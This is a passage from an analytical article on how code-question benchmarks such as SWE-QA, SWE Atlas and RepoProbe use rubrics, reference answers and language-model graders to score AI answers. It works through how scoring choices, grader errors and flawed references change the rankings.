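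StackRepoQA offers a cleaner comparison because both graders scored the same answers. On questions that were actually about the matched project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers 5.88 and GPT-4o's 6.77. GPT-4o gave its own answers 7.08 and Claude's 7.21. Alebachew and colleagues used two graders because models can favour their own answers, but each model scored the other's answers higher. GPT-4o's average across the two graders is higher, at 6.93 to Claude's 6.54, almost entirely because of the scores Claude gave.

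### Adding up the marks

A total hides which categories the marks came from. Here are Kimi K2's SWE-QA scores without the repository and with SWE-agent:

| | No repository | With SWE-agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.41 | 11.84 | +4.43 |
| Completeness | 4.93 | 11.72 | +6.79 |
| Relevance | 15.23 | 15.88 | +0.65 |
| Clarity | 15.75 | 14.48 | −1.27 |
| Coherence | 8.15 | 13.80 | +5.65 |
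| Total | 51.47 | 67.72 | +16.25 |

Without the repository, the model scored 51.47 out of 100, and 30.98 of those points, or 60%, came from relevance and clarity. It got 12.34 out of 40, or 31%, for accuracy and completeness together. With SWE-agent, that score almost doubled to 23.56, or 59%, while the total rose by about a third.

Answers written without the repository score high on relevance and clarity because a model can write readable prose on the right topic without knowing the code. In an example from Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 in OpenHands was asked how a test that checks glossary terms connects to the translation system in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The answer described Sphinx's general structure and earned good marks for relevance and clarity. But it said the wrong component does the check and never mentioned the class that does it, so it got 5 out of 20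 for accuracy and 4 for completeness.

The same thing happens in *SWE-QA-Pro*. When models answer without the repository, relevance and clarity make up 61% to 71% of each model's total. Across all 22 combinations of model and set-up, average relevance varies from 8.09 to 9.02 out of 10, while average accuracy varies from 2.34 to 7.34. Relevance adds nearly the same amount to every total, so it does little to separate the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13 points out of 50 (26% of the maximum) when it could explore the code. Its combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from 30% to 74% of the maximum for those two categories.

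A category that gave every model the same score would not affect a ranking, but clarity scores vary, often in the opposite direction to accuracy. In SWE-QA, clarity fell for all six models when they used SWE-agent and for five of the six when they used OpenHands. In SWE-QA-Pro, the drop in clarity was enough to reverse a result. When Llama 3.3 70B could explore the code, its scores rose by 0.50 for accuracy, 0.36 for completeness and 0.43 for coherence. But it lost 0.59 for relevance and 1.29 for clarity, so its total fell from 24.32 to 23.73.

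Adding up five equally weighted categories lets one point of clarity make up for one point of accuracy. A reader might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a big gain in readability, but none of the papers argues for a one-for-one trade. In the DeepRepoQA study, Peng and colleagues found that clarity averaged 15.1 while accuracy averaged 10.5, and they call accuracy and completeness the meaningful signals of quality, yet they still give all five categories equal weight.

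*SWE-QA-Pro* uses different weights when it trains a model. There the score that the model learns to maximise is

*r* = (0.3 × accuracy + 0.2 × completeness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × clarity + 0.2 × coherence) / 10

The researchers chose these weights for training to discourage "fluent but incorrect answers". Under the same weights, Llama's benchmark score is 0.425 without the code and 0.431 with it, so the small fall becomes a small rise. Their concern applies just as much to the benchmark, where they kept the weights equal.

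Different weights also change which system ranks first on SWE-QA. The table shows the five systems with the highest totals, including Cursor, a commercial programming tool. The last column applies the training weights to the 20-point scores, without dividing by 10.

| System | All five categories (out of 100) | Accuracy and completeness (out of 40) | Training weights (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
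| GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | **70.79** | 23.86 | 13.83 |
| Cursor | 70.66 | 23.55 | 13.74 |
| GLM-4.6 in OpenHands | 70.15 | 24.61 | **13.84** |
| GLM-4.6 in SWE-agent | 69.85 | **24.68** | 13.72 |
| GPT-5.1 in SWE-agent | 69.20 | 24.38 | 13.50 |

A different system comes first under each of the three formulas for adding the marks. The gaps are tiny, and Peng and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the safest reading is that these systems are about equally good. The big differences appear under all three formulas. For example, Kimi K2 scores much higher with SWE-agent than without access to the repository.

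### Specificity and the ceiling

Zhang and colleagues left out clarity and reasoning because they cared more about whether a model had found the right code and reported accurate facts than about how well it wrote. That is a good reason to drop clarity but a weaker one to drop coherence, which concerns whether the facts support the conclusion. A quarter of Code-QA-Bench's questions are about why the code is as it is, and an answer to one of these can list true facts without explaining anything.

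In place of these categories they added specificity, as evidence that a model had really looked through the project. The score for question *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (accuracyᵢ + completenessᵢ + specificityᵢ) / 15

and the benchmark score is the mean of *s*ᵢ over all the questions. Dividing by 15, the maximum, puts each score between 0 and 1.

The prompt's test for specificity is whether an answer refers to specific files and functions, not whether they are the right ones, although a wrong name may lower the accuracy score. On the 100 questions for which the paper gives separate category scores, models with no access to the project averaged between 3.54 and 4.05 for specificity but only 2.43 to 3.28 for accuracy. The false answer about `load_timeout` names `get`, `None` and `int(0)`, so a grader might give it 5 for specificity. With 1 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, its score would be 8/15, or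 0.53. Without specificity, it would be 3/10, or 0.30.

Once the models could see the code, they all averaged at least 4.78 for specificity. A score this close to the maximum can hardly distinguish between models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the category in future. They also report a check on its effect. Leaving specificity out, they say, changes the differences between conditions by no more than 3%, so the benefit of seeing the code comes almost entirely from accuracy and completeness. The appendix they cite for this contains scores by project instead, but the category scores for the 100 questions allow a similar calculation:

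| Average gain over four models | With specificity | Without specificity |
|---|---|---|
| From seeing the code | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| From also seeing the documentation | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The first row matches the paper's figure but doesn't support its explanation. Leaving out specificity doesn't change the gain because specificity also rose by 0.23 of its maximum, the same as the average rise in the other two categories. It therefore supplied about a third of the gain. In the second row, leaving out specificity increases the benefit of documentation by about half. Specificity was already near its maximum before the models saw the documentation, so including it lowered the average improvement. The paper concludes that seeing the code helps three times as much as seeing the documentation, but without specificity the ratio is closer to two.

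The overall scores are also close to a ceiling. On the main set of 528 questions, three of the four models scored between 0.873 and 0.892 when they could see code without documentation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the saturated specificity score, a generous limit of 60 steps for exploring the project, and the models' skill at reading code. The benchmark therefore has little room to show that one of these three models is better than another, or that a future model has improved.

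### Where reference answers come from

All five schemes give the grader a reference answer. Language models wrote most of the text in SWE-QA's reference answers. Peng and colleagues retrieved relevant code for each question, and a language model drafted an answer with help from four experienced developers. Two experts then independently checked every claim and revised the draft, and a third joined in if they disagreed significantly. The corrections changed an average of 42 words per answer, and the answers average 267 words.

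A small number of edits could mean that the drafts were good or that the experts accepted too much of them. The experts also used Cursor, which came second in the benchmark, to help write and check the references. Nothing in the results shows that this helped Cursor, but a system whose suggestions shaped a reference could have an advantage when a grader compares its answers with that reference.

Reference answers vary in length between projects, averaging 76 words for Reflex and 508 for Conan, although the benchmark has 48 questions about each. The grader must lower the scores of answers much shorter or less detailed than the reference, so equally long and detailed answers could count as complete for one project and incomplete for another. The average total scores don't show this effect, at 65.9 for Reflex and 64.5 for Conan, but the paper doesn't give completeness scores by project.

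For *SWE-QA-Pro*, the programming tool Claude Code explored each project and wrote a reference answer. People then explored the project themselves, wrote their own answers and compared them with Claude Code's, and an expert did a final review. This protects better against a plausible but wrong draft than editing the draft alone would.

However, an earlier step tends to favour questions with bad reference answers. To remove easy questions, the researchers had three models answer without seeing the code, scored their answers against Claude Code's reference answers, and discarded questions on which all three did well. If a reference was wrong, correct answers would have scored badly against it, and the question would have looked hard enough to keep. The later human review may have caught many of these errors, but they were probably more common in the questions that reached it than in the original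 set.

Code-QA-Bench has no human review. Claude Opus 4.6 explores the code and writes a reference answer. Another model call compares this answer with the documentation it started from, and then Claude derives a question and a list of key points from the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that 38.4% of the references passed the comparison and 61.6% had minor discrepancies, such as slight imprecision. They kept both groups and dropped only references with significant contradictions. Some discrepancies might come from the documentation, which can be out of date. A further check removes claims that can't be verified from the code, which should catch some of the errors. But a model decides which discrepancies are minor, and nobody has measured how many references are wrong.

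Writing the answer before the question guarantees that the question has an answer, but it can also produce key points that aren't needed to answer it. For example, one question asks how the testing framework pytest handles failures in its clean-up functions, and how it combines several errors. One of the key points is that pytest runs these functions in reverse order. A developer could answer both parts fully without mentioning this and still lose marks for completeness.

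### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

If the reference answer for `load_timeout` wrongly says that the string `"0"` also makes the function return 30, an answer that gives the correct result for the string loses marks for both accuracy and completeness, while an answer with the same mistake gets full marks. More careful graders would only apply the error more consistently, because they can't check the reference against the code.

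Errors like this do more damage when a tested model shares them. Let *p* be the share of points in the references that are wrong, *a* the share of the correct points that a model makes, and *m* the share of the wrong points on which it makes the same mistake as the reference. The model's expected score for completeness, as a fraction of the maximum, is then

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pm*

If 10% of the points in the reference answers are wrong, a model that makes 90% of the correct points and none of the wrong ones scores 0.81. A model that makes only 86% of the correct points but half of the wrong ones scores higher, at about 0.82 (0.774 + 0.05). The second model might be the one that wrote the references, or a closely related model with similar weaknesses.

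In Code-QA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers and was also one of the four models tested. Zhang and colleagues consider any resulting bias negligible on their main measure because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in writing the references, scored 0.892 to Claude's 0.891. But this doesn't rule out a bias, since DeepSeek might have been clearly ahead with references from another source. When the models could also read the documentation, Claude led by 0.918 to 0.899, and they attribute Claude's improvement to its role in writing the references.

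A reference can also be correct but too narrow. Suppose an answer about `load_timeout` adds that an empty string makes the function return 30. This is true and possibly useful, but it earns no marks for completeness because it isn't one of the three points in the full answer. Under SWE-QA's rules, the answer might even lose marks for it. Peng and colleagues tell the grader that "any deviation, omission, or inaccuracy should result in score reduction", and ask it to consider lowering the relevance score for information that isn't in the reference. They make an exception for additions that are clearly relevant and accurate, but a grader without the code can only recognise an accurate addition from general knowledge, which might be enough for a fact about Python but not for one about how a particular project's files fit together.

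The problem is worst for questions with several good answers. One SWE-QA question in the DeepRepoQA study asks how to redesign a collapsible panel so that its visual theme can change while the program is running. The reference answer uses variables in the page's style sheet. The tool gave a different method, which Peng and colleagues judged technically sound. Its answer got 7 out of 20 for accuracy, 8 for completeness and, although it addressed exactly what the question asked, only 9 for relevance. Peng and colleagues call the result partly an "evaluation artefact", because the graders had only one solution to compare it with.

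Another weakness of references copied from public sites is that models may have seen them in training. Alebachew and colleagues found answers that repeated the accepted Stack Overflow reply almost word for word. They also compared each model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ended. On the newer questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 6.59 to 5.44 out of 10, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, though the newer questions may also have been harder. A grader that rewards agreement with the reference will give a memorised reply full marks, even if the model could not have worked out the answer from the code.

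## Rubrics written for each question, and tests of rubric designs

Three benchmarks for questions about code, RubberDuckBench, SWE Atlas and RepoProbe, rely mainly on rubrics written for each question. A mistake in such a rubric affects the score of every answer to its question.

### Deductions in RubberDuckBench

Mohammed and colleagues took their questions from reviewers' comments on changes to 13 open-source projects. Most comments were unsuitable. In samples of 100 per language, only 23% of Java comments, 35% of C++ comments and 49% of Python comments involved reasoning about what the code does. The others mostly suggested small edits or discussed what the program should do. Claude Opus 4.1 rewrote comments as self-contained questions and picked out suitable ones. The researchers then checked its choices and, for each language, kept the first five questions that three of the researchers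 agreed on.

The question about looking up a key in a C++ map comes from Mantid, one of the benchmark's 13 open-source projects. A programmer had changed a function to look up a label in a map, a table of keys and values, with `at` instead of square brackets, and a reviewer asked why. If the key is missing, `at` causes an error, while square brackets add a new entry to the map. This function is marked `const`, which means it must leave the object's data unchanged, so C++ doesn't allow it to use square brackets on the map.

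To write a rubric, the researchers studied the project and the reviewers' discussion, and confirmed the right answer with their test scripts. Three of them drafted rubrics separately, then agreed on one version. They tried it on a random sample of models' answers and revised it, a procedure inspired by how Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, are marked. Each rubric took about 12 person-hours, or 180 for the whole benchmark. At that rate, rubrics for SWE-QA's 720 questions would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

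Every answer starts with full marks and loses points for faults. The rubric for the Mantid question has 7 points:

| Criterion | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a difference? | 2 | 1 for not saying; 2 for wrongly saying there is none |
| Missing keys | 3 | 1 for not mentioning that the two methods treat missing keys differently; 1 for not mentioning that this code never looks up a missing key; 2 for implying that it might |
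| `const` functions | 2 | 1 for not mentioning that the function is `const`; 1 for not explaining that this rules out square brackets |

Suppose a model gives this answer: "Yes. If the key is missing, `at` throws an exception, while `[]` adds an empty entry. `at` is safer here because an unknown key would cause an error instead of a blank label."

The answer describes C++ correctly, so it keeps both points for saying there is a difference. It loses 2 points for implying that missing keys are a concern in this code and 2 for ignoring `const`, which leaves 3 out of 7. It also fails to mention that the code never looks up a missing key, and if that deduction applies too, the score is 2. It is unclear from the wording whether it does, and the deductions for missing keys add up to 4 on a criterion worth 3.

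A blank answer would also score 2. It would lose 1 point for not saying whether there is a difference, 2 for omissions about missing keys and 2 for omissions about `const`. The rubric deducts more for false statements than for omissions, so an answer can lose some of the points only by saying something false. The heavier penalty is reasonable, since a programmer can notice a gap and ask again but may act on a false statement. However, it means the models' average score of 60% doesn't show that they made 60% of the required points.

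Omissions can still lower a score more in total than false statements do. Qwen 3 Coder lost 17.8 percentage points to false statements, the most of any model, but about 32 to omissions. No model got full marks in all three attempts on more than two of the 15 questions. The benchmark also has too few questions to separate the better models. Grok 4 came first with 69.3%, but its lead over each of the next 12 models was not statistically significant.

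### Yes/no items in SWE Atlas

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 124 questions that professional software engineers wrote about large projects. Many can't be answered well just by reading the code, because they are about what the software does while running. Each question has a list of yes/no items, 10.5 on average, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every one.

One question asks why the email program SimpleLogin sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. The reference answer requires three observations of the running program. GPT-5.4 set up the software and demonstrated two of them, including a reply going to the wrong user, but never tested a reply that matched no contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 67% of the rubric items and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33%. All three answers failed. A pass is easy to interpret under this rule, but the pass rate treats an answer with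 one gap the same as one with almost nothing right. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 40.8% of the time.

### Faulty items

When one failed item fails the whole answer, the wording of each item matters a great deal. These are some ways an item about `load_timeout` could go wrong:

| Fault | Item | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over-prescriptive | "Says that `bool(0)` is `False`" | Fails a correct explanation that doesn't mention `bool` |
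| Ambiguous | "Explains what happens with the string" | One grader accepts "it gives a different result", while another wants the value and the reason |
| Not asked for | "Mentions that an empty string gives 30" | Fails an answer that covers the whole question |
| Overlapping | "Says the string gives a different result" and "Says the string gives 0" | One mistake costs two items |
| Too weak | "States whether the string gives the same result" | Passes an answer that wrongly says it does |

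Raghavendra and colleagues had the question writers supply a reference solution that satisfied every rubric item, so no item was impossible to satisfy. Three experts then checked each rubric independently, and the researchers removed any item that at least two experts called invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

How well this works depends on how often experts notice bad items. If each expert has an independent 70% chance of noticing a bad item, the two-out-of-three rule removes 78% of them. Removing every item that even one expert objects to would raise this to 97%. But if each expert also objects to 10% of good items, the stricter rule would discard 27% of the good items instead of 3%.

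Some doubtful items got through. In one question, a programmer asks how Grafana, a program for monitoring other systems, handles alerts under heavy load. The last of the rubric's 11 items requires the answer to describe how Grafana retries failed evaluations. The programmer never mentions retries. They could come up in explaining what happens when a data source stops responding, but an answer could cover everything the programmer asked and still fail this item.

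Another item in the same rubric requires the answer to report whether results appear out of order, and gives the correct finding only as an example. A grader who applied the wording literally would pass an answer that reported the wrong finding. SWE Atlas also has negative items, which an answer fails if it contains a specified fault, but this rubric has none.

### How errors add up when every item must pass

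Even with perfect items, graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a satisfied item with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent. An answer that satisfies all *n* items then passes with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 2% and there are 10 items, a perfect answer has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of passing. The grader therefore fails 18% of perfect answers, even though it judges 98% of their items correctly.

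| Satisfied items wrongly failed | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If the score were the share of items satisfied, a perfect answer would average 98% when *f* is 2%, however many items there were.

Wrongly passing an item matters less. If the grader also passes 2% of unsatisfied items, an answer that misses one of 10 items passes only 1.7% of the time, because the grader has to make a mistake on that item and none on the other nine. The rule therefore makes the pass rate too low unless nearly all answers are bad.

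The effect on comparisons depends on whether the grader makes mistakes equally often with each model. If two models answer 50% and 40% of questions perfectly, and *f* is 2% for both, their pass rates are about 41% and 33%, so the order is right but the gap is smaller. If both models answer 50% perfectly, but *f* is 2% for one and 4% for the other, perhaps because the second phrases its answers less conventionally, their pass rates are also about 41% and 33%. The second model then looks clearly worse, although both gave the same share of perfect answers.

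In practice, a grader's mistakes are not fully independent. If a grader misread 2% of answers completely and made no other mistakes, 98% of perfect answers would pass. If the mistakes are random, taking the majority of three verdicts on each item would raise the share of perfect answers that pass from 82% to 99%. But repetition doesn't help when a grader makes the same mistake every time, and SWE Atlas's grader gave identical verdicts on 99.2% of items across five runs. Repetition also doesn't help with faulty items. If 2% of items reject good answers and are scattered at random, 18% of ten-item rubrics contain at least one.

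### RepoProbe's checklists

Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a rubric for each of their 500 questions, which come from public discussions about 50 projects. The model turned each question and its accepted answer into one to four items worth 9 points in total. A tenth point is for clarity and organisation.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked whether the project's code and the question contained the evidence needed for each item. Human reviewers then checked that the items were correct and didn't combine separate points. They discarded more than half of the questions they reviewed, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the project.

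The scoring gives coherence little weight. Only the single point for clarity covers incoherent structure, and it also has to cover serious fabrication. An answer that includes every point in the reference but adds a false claim about something else can therefore still get 9 out of 10. RubberDuckBench, by contrast, deducts most for false statements, at least when the rubric's writers foresaw them.

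RepoProbe adds the points together, so one missed item doesn't fail the answer. It also reports how often each model gets full marks. GPT-5.2 has the highest average score, 62.7% against 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus gets full marks on more questions, 27.5% against 26.0%. The gaps are small, but they show that the rule for combining marks can change which model comes first, even when the items and verdicts stay the same.

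Checklists based on one accepted answer can also be too narrow. A user of adk-python got an error on Windows when the program tried to create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and asked whether a new setting could change where the program saves its logs. The accepted answer was to copy the file instead of linking to it. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting and satisfied none of the three checklist items, which were finding the cause of the error, proposing a solution that deals with it, and replacing the link with a copy. The low score is fair, since the setting wouldn't fix the error. But an answer that found the cause and proposed skipping the link on Windows would fail the third item even though its solution is reasonable. The first two items also overlap, because a model that misses the cause is unlikely to fix it.

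### Checklists compared with scales

To test whether checklists make scores more consistent, Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade three models' answers five times with their checklists and five times with SWE-QA's general rubric. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Model | General rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% (2.9) | 76.3% (1.7) |
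| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% (3.5) | 71.8% (1.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% (3.3) | 65.6% (2.4) |

The checklists reduced the standard deviation by 41%, 57% and 27%. The paper's claim that they cut the error by more than half is true only for Claude Opus 4.5, at 57%. The checklists also widened the gap between the best and worst models from 9.1 to 10.7 points, so the difference between models was easier to distinguish from noise.

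The checklist scores here are about 14 points higher than the same models' scores on the full benchmark, so the test probably used a subset of the questions. The checklist method also required the grader to write a reason before each score and choose from a few permitted values. These rules alone could have made the scores more consistent. The test measured only self-consistency, so it can't show which method gives more accurate scores.

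### Question-specific rubrics compared with general ones

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' grades for student programs with human marks, using two sets of Java code. One contained 80 students' solutions to an object-oriented programming exam that required seven functions. The other contained 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. Two final-year students together marked every program. Several language models then graded the programs with either a general or a question-specific rubric, and the researchers combined the models' scores, mainly by majority vote. The table shows the correlation with the human marks.

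| | Object-oriented exam | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Question-specific rubric | 0.900 | 0.825 |

The question-specific rubric was much better for the algorithm problems but made no difference for the exam. The researchers attribute this to the exam solutions being all alike. The graders also had a reference solution, and most students' answers were close to it, so a rubric added little. The algorithm problems had several good solutions. For example, to check whether two words are anagrams, a student could count the letters or sort them. The rubric lists marks for three approaches, and a model first identifies which one the student used.

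The same reasoning should apply to questions about code. In the SWE-QA question about the collapsible panel, the graders marked down a sound solution because the reference answer used a different one. A rubric that lists several acceptable answers would have helped, though such a rubric helps only if its writer thinks of the alternatives.

The study probably overstates the benefit of question-specific rubrics. The two students used the question-specific rubric to produce the human marks, so a model with the same rubric had an advantage over one with a general rubric. If the question-specific rubric had left out something important, both the students and the model would have ignored it, and their marks would still have correlated highly. A fairer test would compare the model's marks under each kind of rubric with marks from experts who had seen neither.

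### Whole rubrics compared with separate items

Pathak and colleagues also compared giving the grader the whole question-specific rubric at once with giving it one item at a time. They did this only on the object-oriented exam, which was worth 35 marks.

| | Whole rubric | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human marks | 0.912 | 0.742 |
| Average difference from human marks | +2.9 | −11.5 |
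| Consistency ICC | 0.910 | 0.679 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.882 | 0.378 |

Grading one item at a time took off almost a third of the available marks, even with instructions to grade liberally. The large gap between the two ICCs in the second column shows that much of the disagreement was a difference in severity. But the lower correlation shows that the model also ranked the programs less well, which a constant correction couldn't fix.

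The researchers think that a model given only one rubric item awards no marks unless the code meets that item completely. Another possible cause is that the model penalises the same mistake repeatedly. In one of their examples, a student creates a list incorrectly but then uses it properly, and the human graders took off one mark out of nine. A model given only the item about adding a player to the list might fail that item too, because the list doesn't exist, even though the student has already lost a mark for that mistake.

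Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, also favour giving the grader everything at once. Their data were 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, records of AI systems trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests, with no questions about code. Experts or other trained people had scored all of it. The graders were five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

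The simplest method sent the whole rubric in one request. A second made a separate request for each item and added up the yes/no verdicts. In a third, a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 artificial examples. Error was the average distance between the model's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. The third method did consistently worse than simpler methods. Separate requests for each item had no consistent advantage, although they may help with small models or long lists of items.

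The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with a single rubric, comes from a comparison with other grading models that also used a single rubric, so it doesn't measure the effect of keeping the rubric whole. The evidence against splitting the rubric comes from the comparisons between methods, where the single rubric's advantage was less consistent.

The RAND report and the study of student programs largely agree on how to present a rubric. RAND recommends a simple rubric and the other study a detailed one, but RAND's single rubric could also be detailed. Each biology question had its own list of 1 to 22 criteria, and the grader received the whole list in one request. The study of student programs also found that question-specific content helped, an effect RAND didn't test.

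The RAND report and RepoProbe are harder to reconcile. The RAND report found that splitting criteria made scores less accurate, while RepoProbe found that checklists made scores more consistent, but both findings can be true. RAND's method split broad criteria for qualities such as good argument into smaller ones that a model wrote. RepoProbe's checklists divide an accepted answer into facts, which are easier to check separately, and the grader still sees the whole checklist at once. RepoProbe also has no human scores, so its more consistent scores could be less accurate.

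SWE Atlas's grader judges each item independently, much like the method that was so strict with student programs, but it can't be nearly as strict. If it wrongly failed a third of satisfied items at random, fewer than 2% of perfect ten-item answers would pass, but GPT-5.4 passed 40.8% of the time. SWE Atlas's items were also written to make sense on their own, whereas the exam rubric lists successive steps of one program. That may explain why separate grading works better for SWE Atlas, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same answers about code.

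### Rubrics written by models

Human-written rubrics are expensive, so it matters whether models can write good ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests of many kinds, about 24% of them on coding. A model had to choose the better answer in each pair, using either a rubric it had written or one written by people. Both kinds of rubric came from the request alone, without sight of the answers. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the human preference:

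| Grader | Own rubric, all pairs | Human rubric, all pairs | Own rubric, coding | Human rubric, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.8% | 84.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.1% | 85.3% | 59.0% | 88.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. Five other models also did better with human rubrics, by 22 to 28 points. Giving them more attempts at writing a rubric didn't help. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

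Depending on the method, the models' rubrics included 26% to 54% of the items in the human rubrics, and 54% to 76% of the models' items matched nothing in the human rubrics. The paper calls these extra items hallucinations, but some may be valid points that the human writers left out.

One request asks for Java code that converts every possible query in SQL, a database language, to the format used by the MongoDB database. The human-written rubric requires an answer to admit that this isn't realistic and say which queries it supports. The model-written rubric assumes full conversion is possible and requires specific software libraries that the user never mentioned. Even if a grader applies it perfectly, it therefore favours an answer that falsely claims to handle every case over a better one that explains the limits.

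The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer only 38.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. RepoProbe's checklist writer also had an easier task, because it could take the important facts from an accepted answer. Still, the result is a good reason to have people check model-written items, as RepoProbe did.

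Good rubrics didn't remove all errors. In one case, a grader noted that an answer lacked the complete, usable code the human rubric required, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Under SWE Atlas's rule, one missing requirement would have failed the answer automatically.

A model that can read the project may write better rubrics. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested this on code changes rather than answers to questions. For each task, a model explored the project as it was before the change and wrote yes/no items with weights from 1 to 3. The number of items depended on the size of the known solution, with 8 items plus one for every 12 changed lines, up to 60. A second model, which couldn't see the project or the weights, judged whether each proposed change satisfied each item. The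 score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of item *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the change satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers compared these scores with test results for 7,291 changes from 15 systems on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. When one change passed the tests and another for the same task failed, the passing change scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failed changes gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often their changes passed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. So the rubrics were much better at comparing systems over many tasks than at judging a single change.

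A rubric cost about 25 cents and each grading about half a cent, whereas a rubric in RubberDuckBench took 12 hours of work. The researchers had used test results to improve the instructions for writing rubrics, but the figure for pairs was about the same, 84%, on tasks they hadn't used for this, so the improvement wasn't limited to the tasks they tuned on.

Gerek and colleagues separate errors caused by bad rubric items from wrong verdicts on good items. Adding another grader can help reveal wrong verdicts but not bad items. The researchers told the model to accept any correct solution, yet among changes that passed the tests, those resembling the known solution scored higher. The gap in scores was largest on items about which files to change, so some items probably favoured one way of solving the problem.

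They also warn that a score of 0.8 means a change meets an estimated 80% of the weighted requirements, not that it has an 80% chance of passing the tests. Scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable, because one rubric may contain harder items than another.

The method could suit questions about code, since the rubric would come from the project itself and wouldn't inherit errors from an accepted answer. But checking the method would be harder, because researchers would need reliable human scores instead of test results.

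## How far human graders agree with each other

Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its scores with human graders' scores, but human graders also disagree with each other. How much they disagree depends on the category being scored, the wording of the rubric and how much they have practised together.

### False statements that people missed

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied people's ratings in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions. ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-3.5, had written one answer in each pair, and a person had written the other. The programmers weren't told which was which, although they guessed correctly 81% of the time. They rated each answer on five-point scales, with these averages over 56 pairs:

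| | Human answer | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

All the differences except the one for comprehensiveness were statistically significant. On average, then, the programmers could tell that ChatGPT's answers were less accurate. But they failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time, even though they could run code and read documentation.

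Seven of the 12 programmers said that thorough, readable and logical explanations had convinced them. The false answer about `load_timeout` would be hard to catch for the same reason. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between missing an error and knowing the topic, though with so few people only a strong link would have shown up. The programmers also had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left about two minutes for each answer.

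Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) judged ChatGPT more favourably in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*. Two of the researchers compared its answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions with the accepted or most popular human answers. They agreed on which answer was better for all but 14 questions, with a kappa of 0.746, and settled those with a third researcher. ChatGPT's answer was judged better on 97 questions. Thirty developers then compared ten pairs of answers each and preferred ChatGPT's in 203 of 300 ratings, whereas the 12 programmers had preferred the human answer 65% of the time.

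The choice of questions may explain some of this difference, since ChatGPT had answered five of the first study's eight questions incorrectly. The two researchers' criteria may also have favoured ChatGPT. They judged relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and reusability, but not accuracy, so they could agree closely without checking whether an answer was true. The developers were asked separately about correctness. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, so neither study shows how good AI answers are now. The evidence about graders is less dated, because people can still mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one.

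### Why a four-level scale failed

Programming teachers sometimes ask students to read a short piece of code and explain its purpose in a sentence. This is close to answering a question about code as an AI would, though the answers come from students and the code is short. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, collected 10,024 such explanations and first tried to grade them on a four-level scale. From highest to lowest, the levels were a summary of the code's purpose, a line-by-line description, a description of one part, and an answer that showed little understanding.

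The graders couldn't apply this scale reliably because it measured only how general an explanation was, while explanations also varied in correctness and ambiguity. For a function that returned the position of the smallest number in a list, one student wrote "place of smallest", which is vague but not wrong. Another student's answer was clearer but said the function would print the position instead of returning it. Both answers describe the code's purpose, but the scale didn't specify how much to deduct for vagueness or mistakes. It also had only four levels, so a one-level difference was a large disagreement.

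The researchers considered scoring the three qualities separately but thought it would take too long. They also didn't need every combination, since it hardly matters whether a badly wrong answer is ambiguous as well. They settled on one scale with seven levels:

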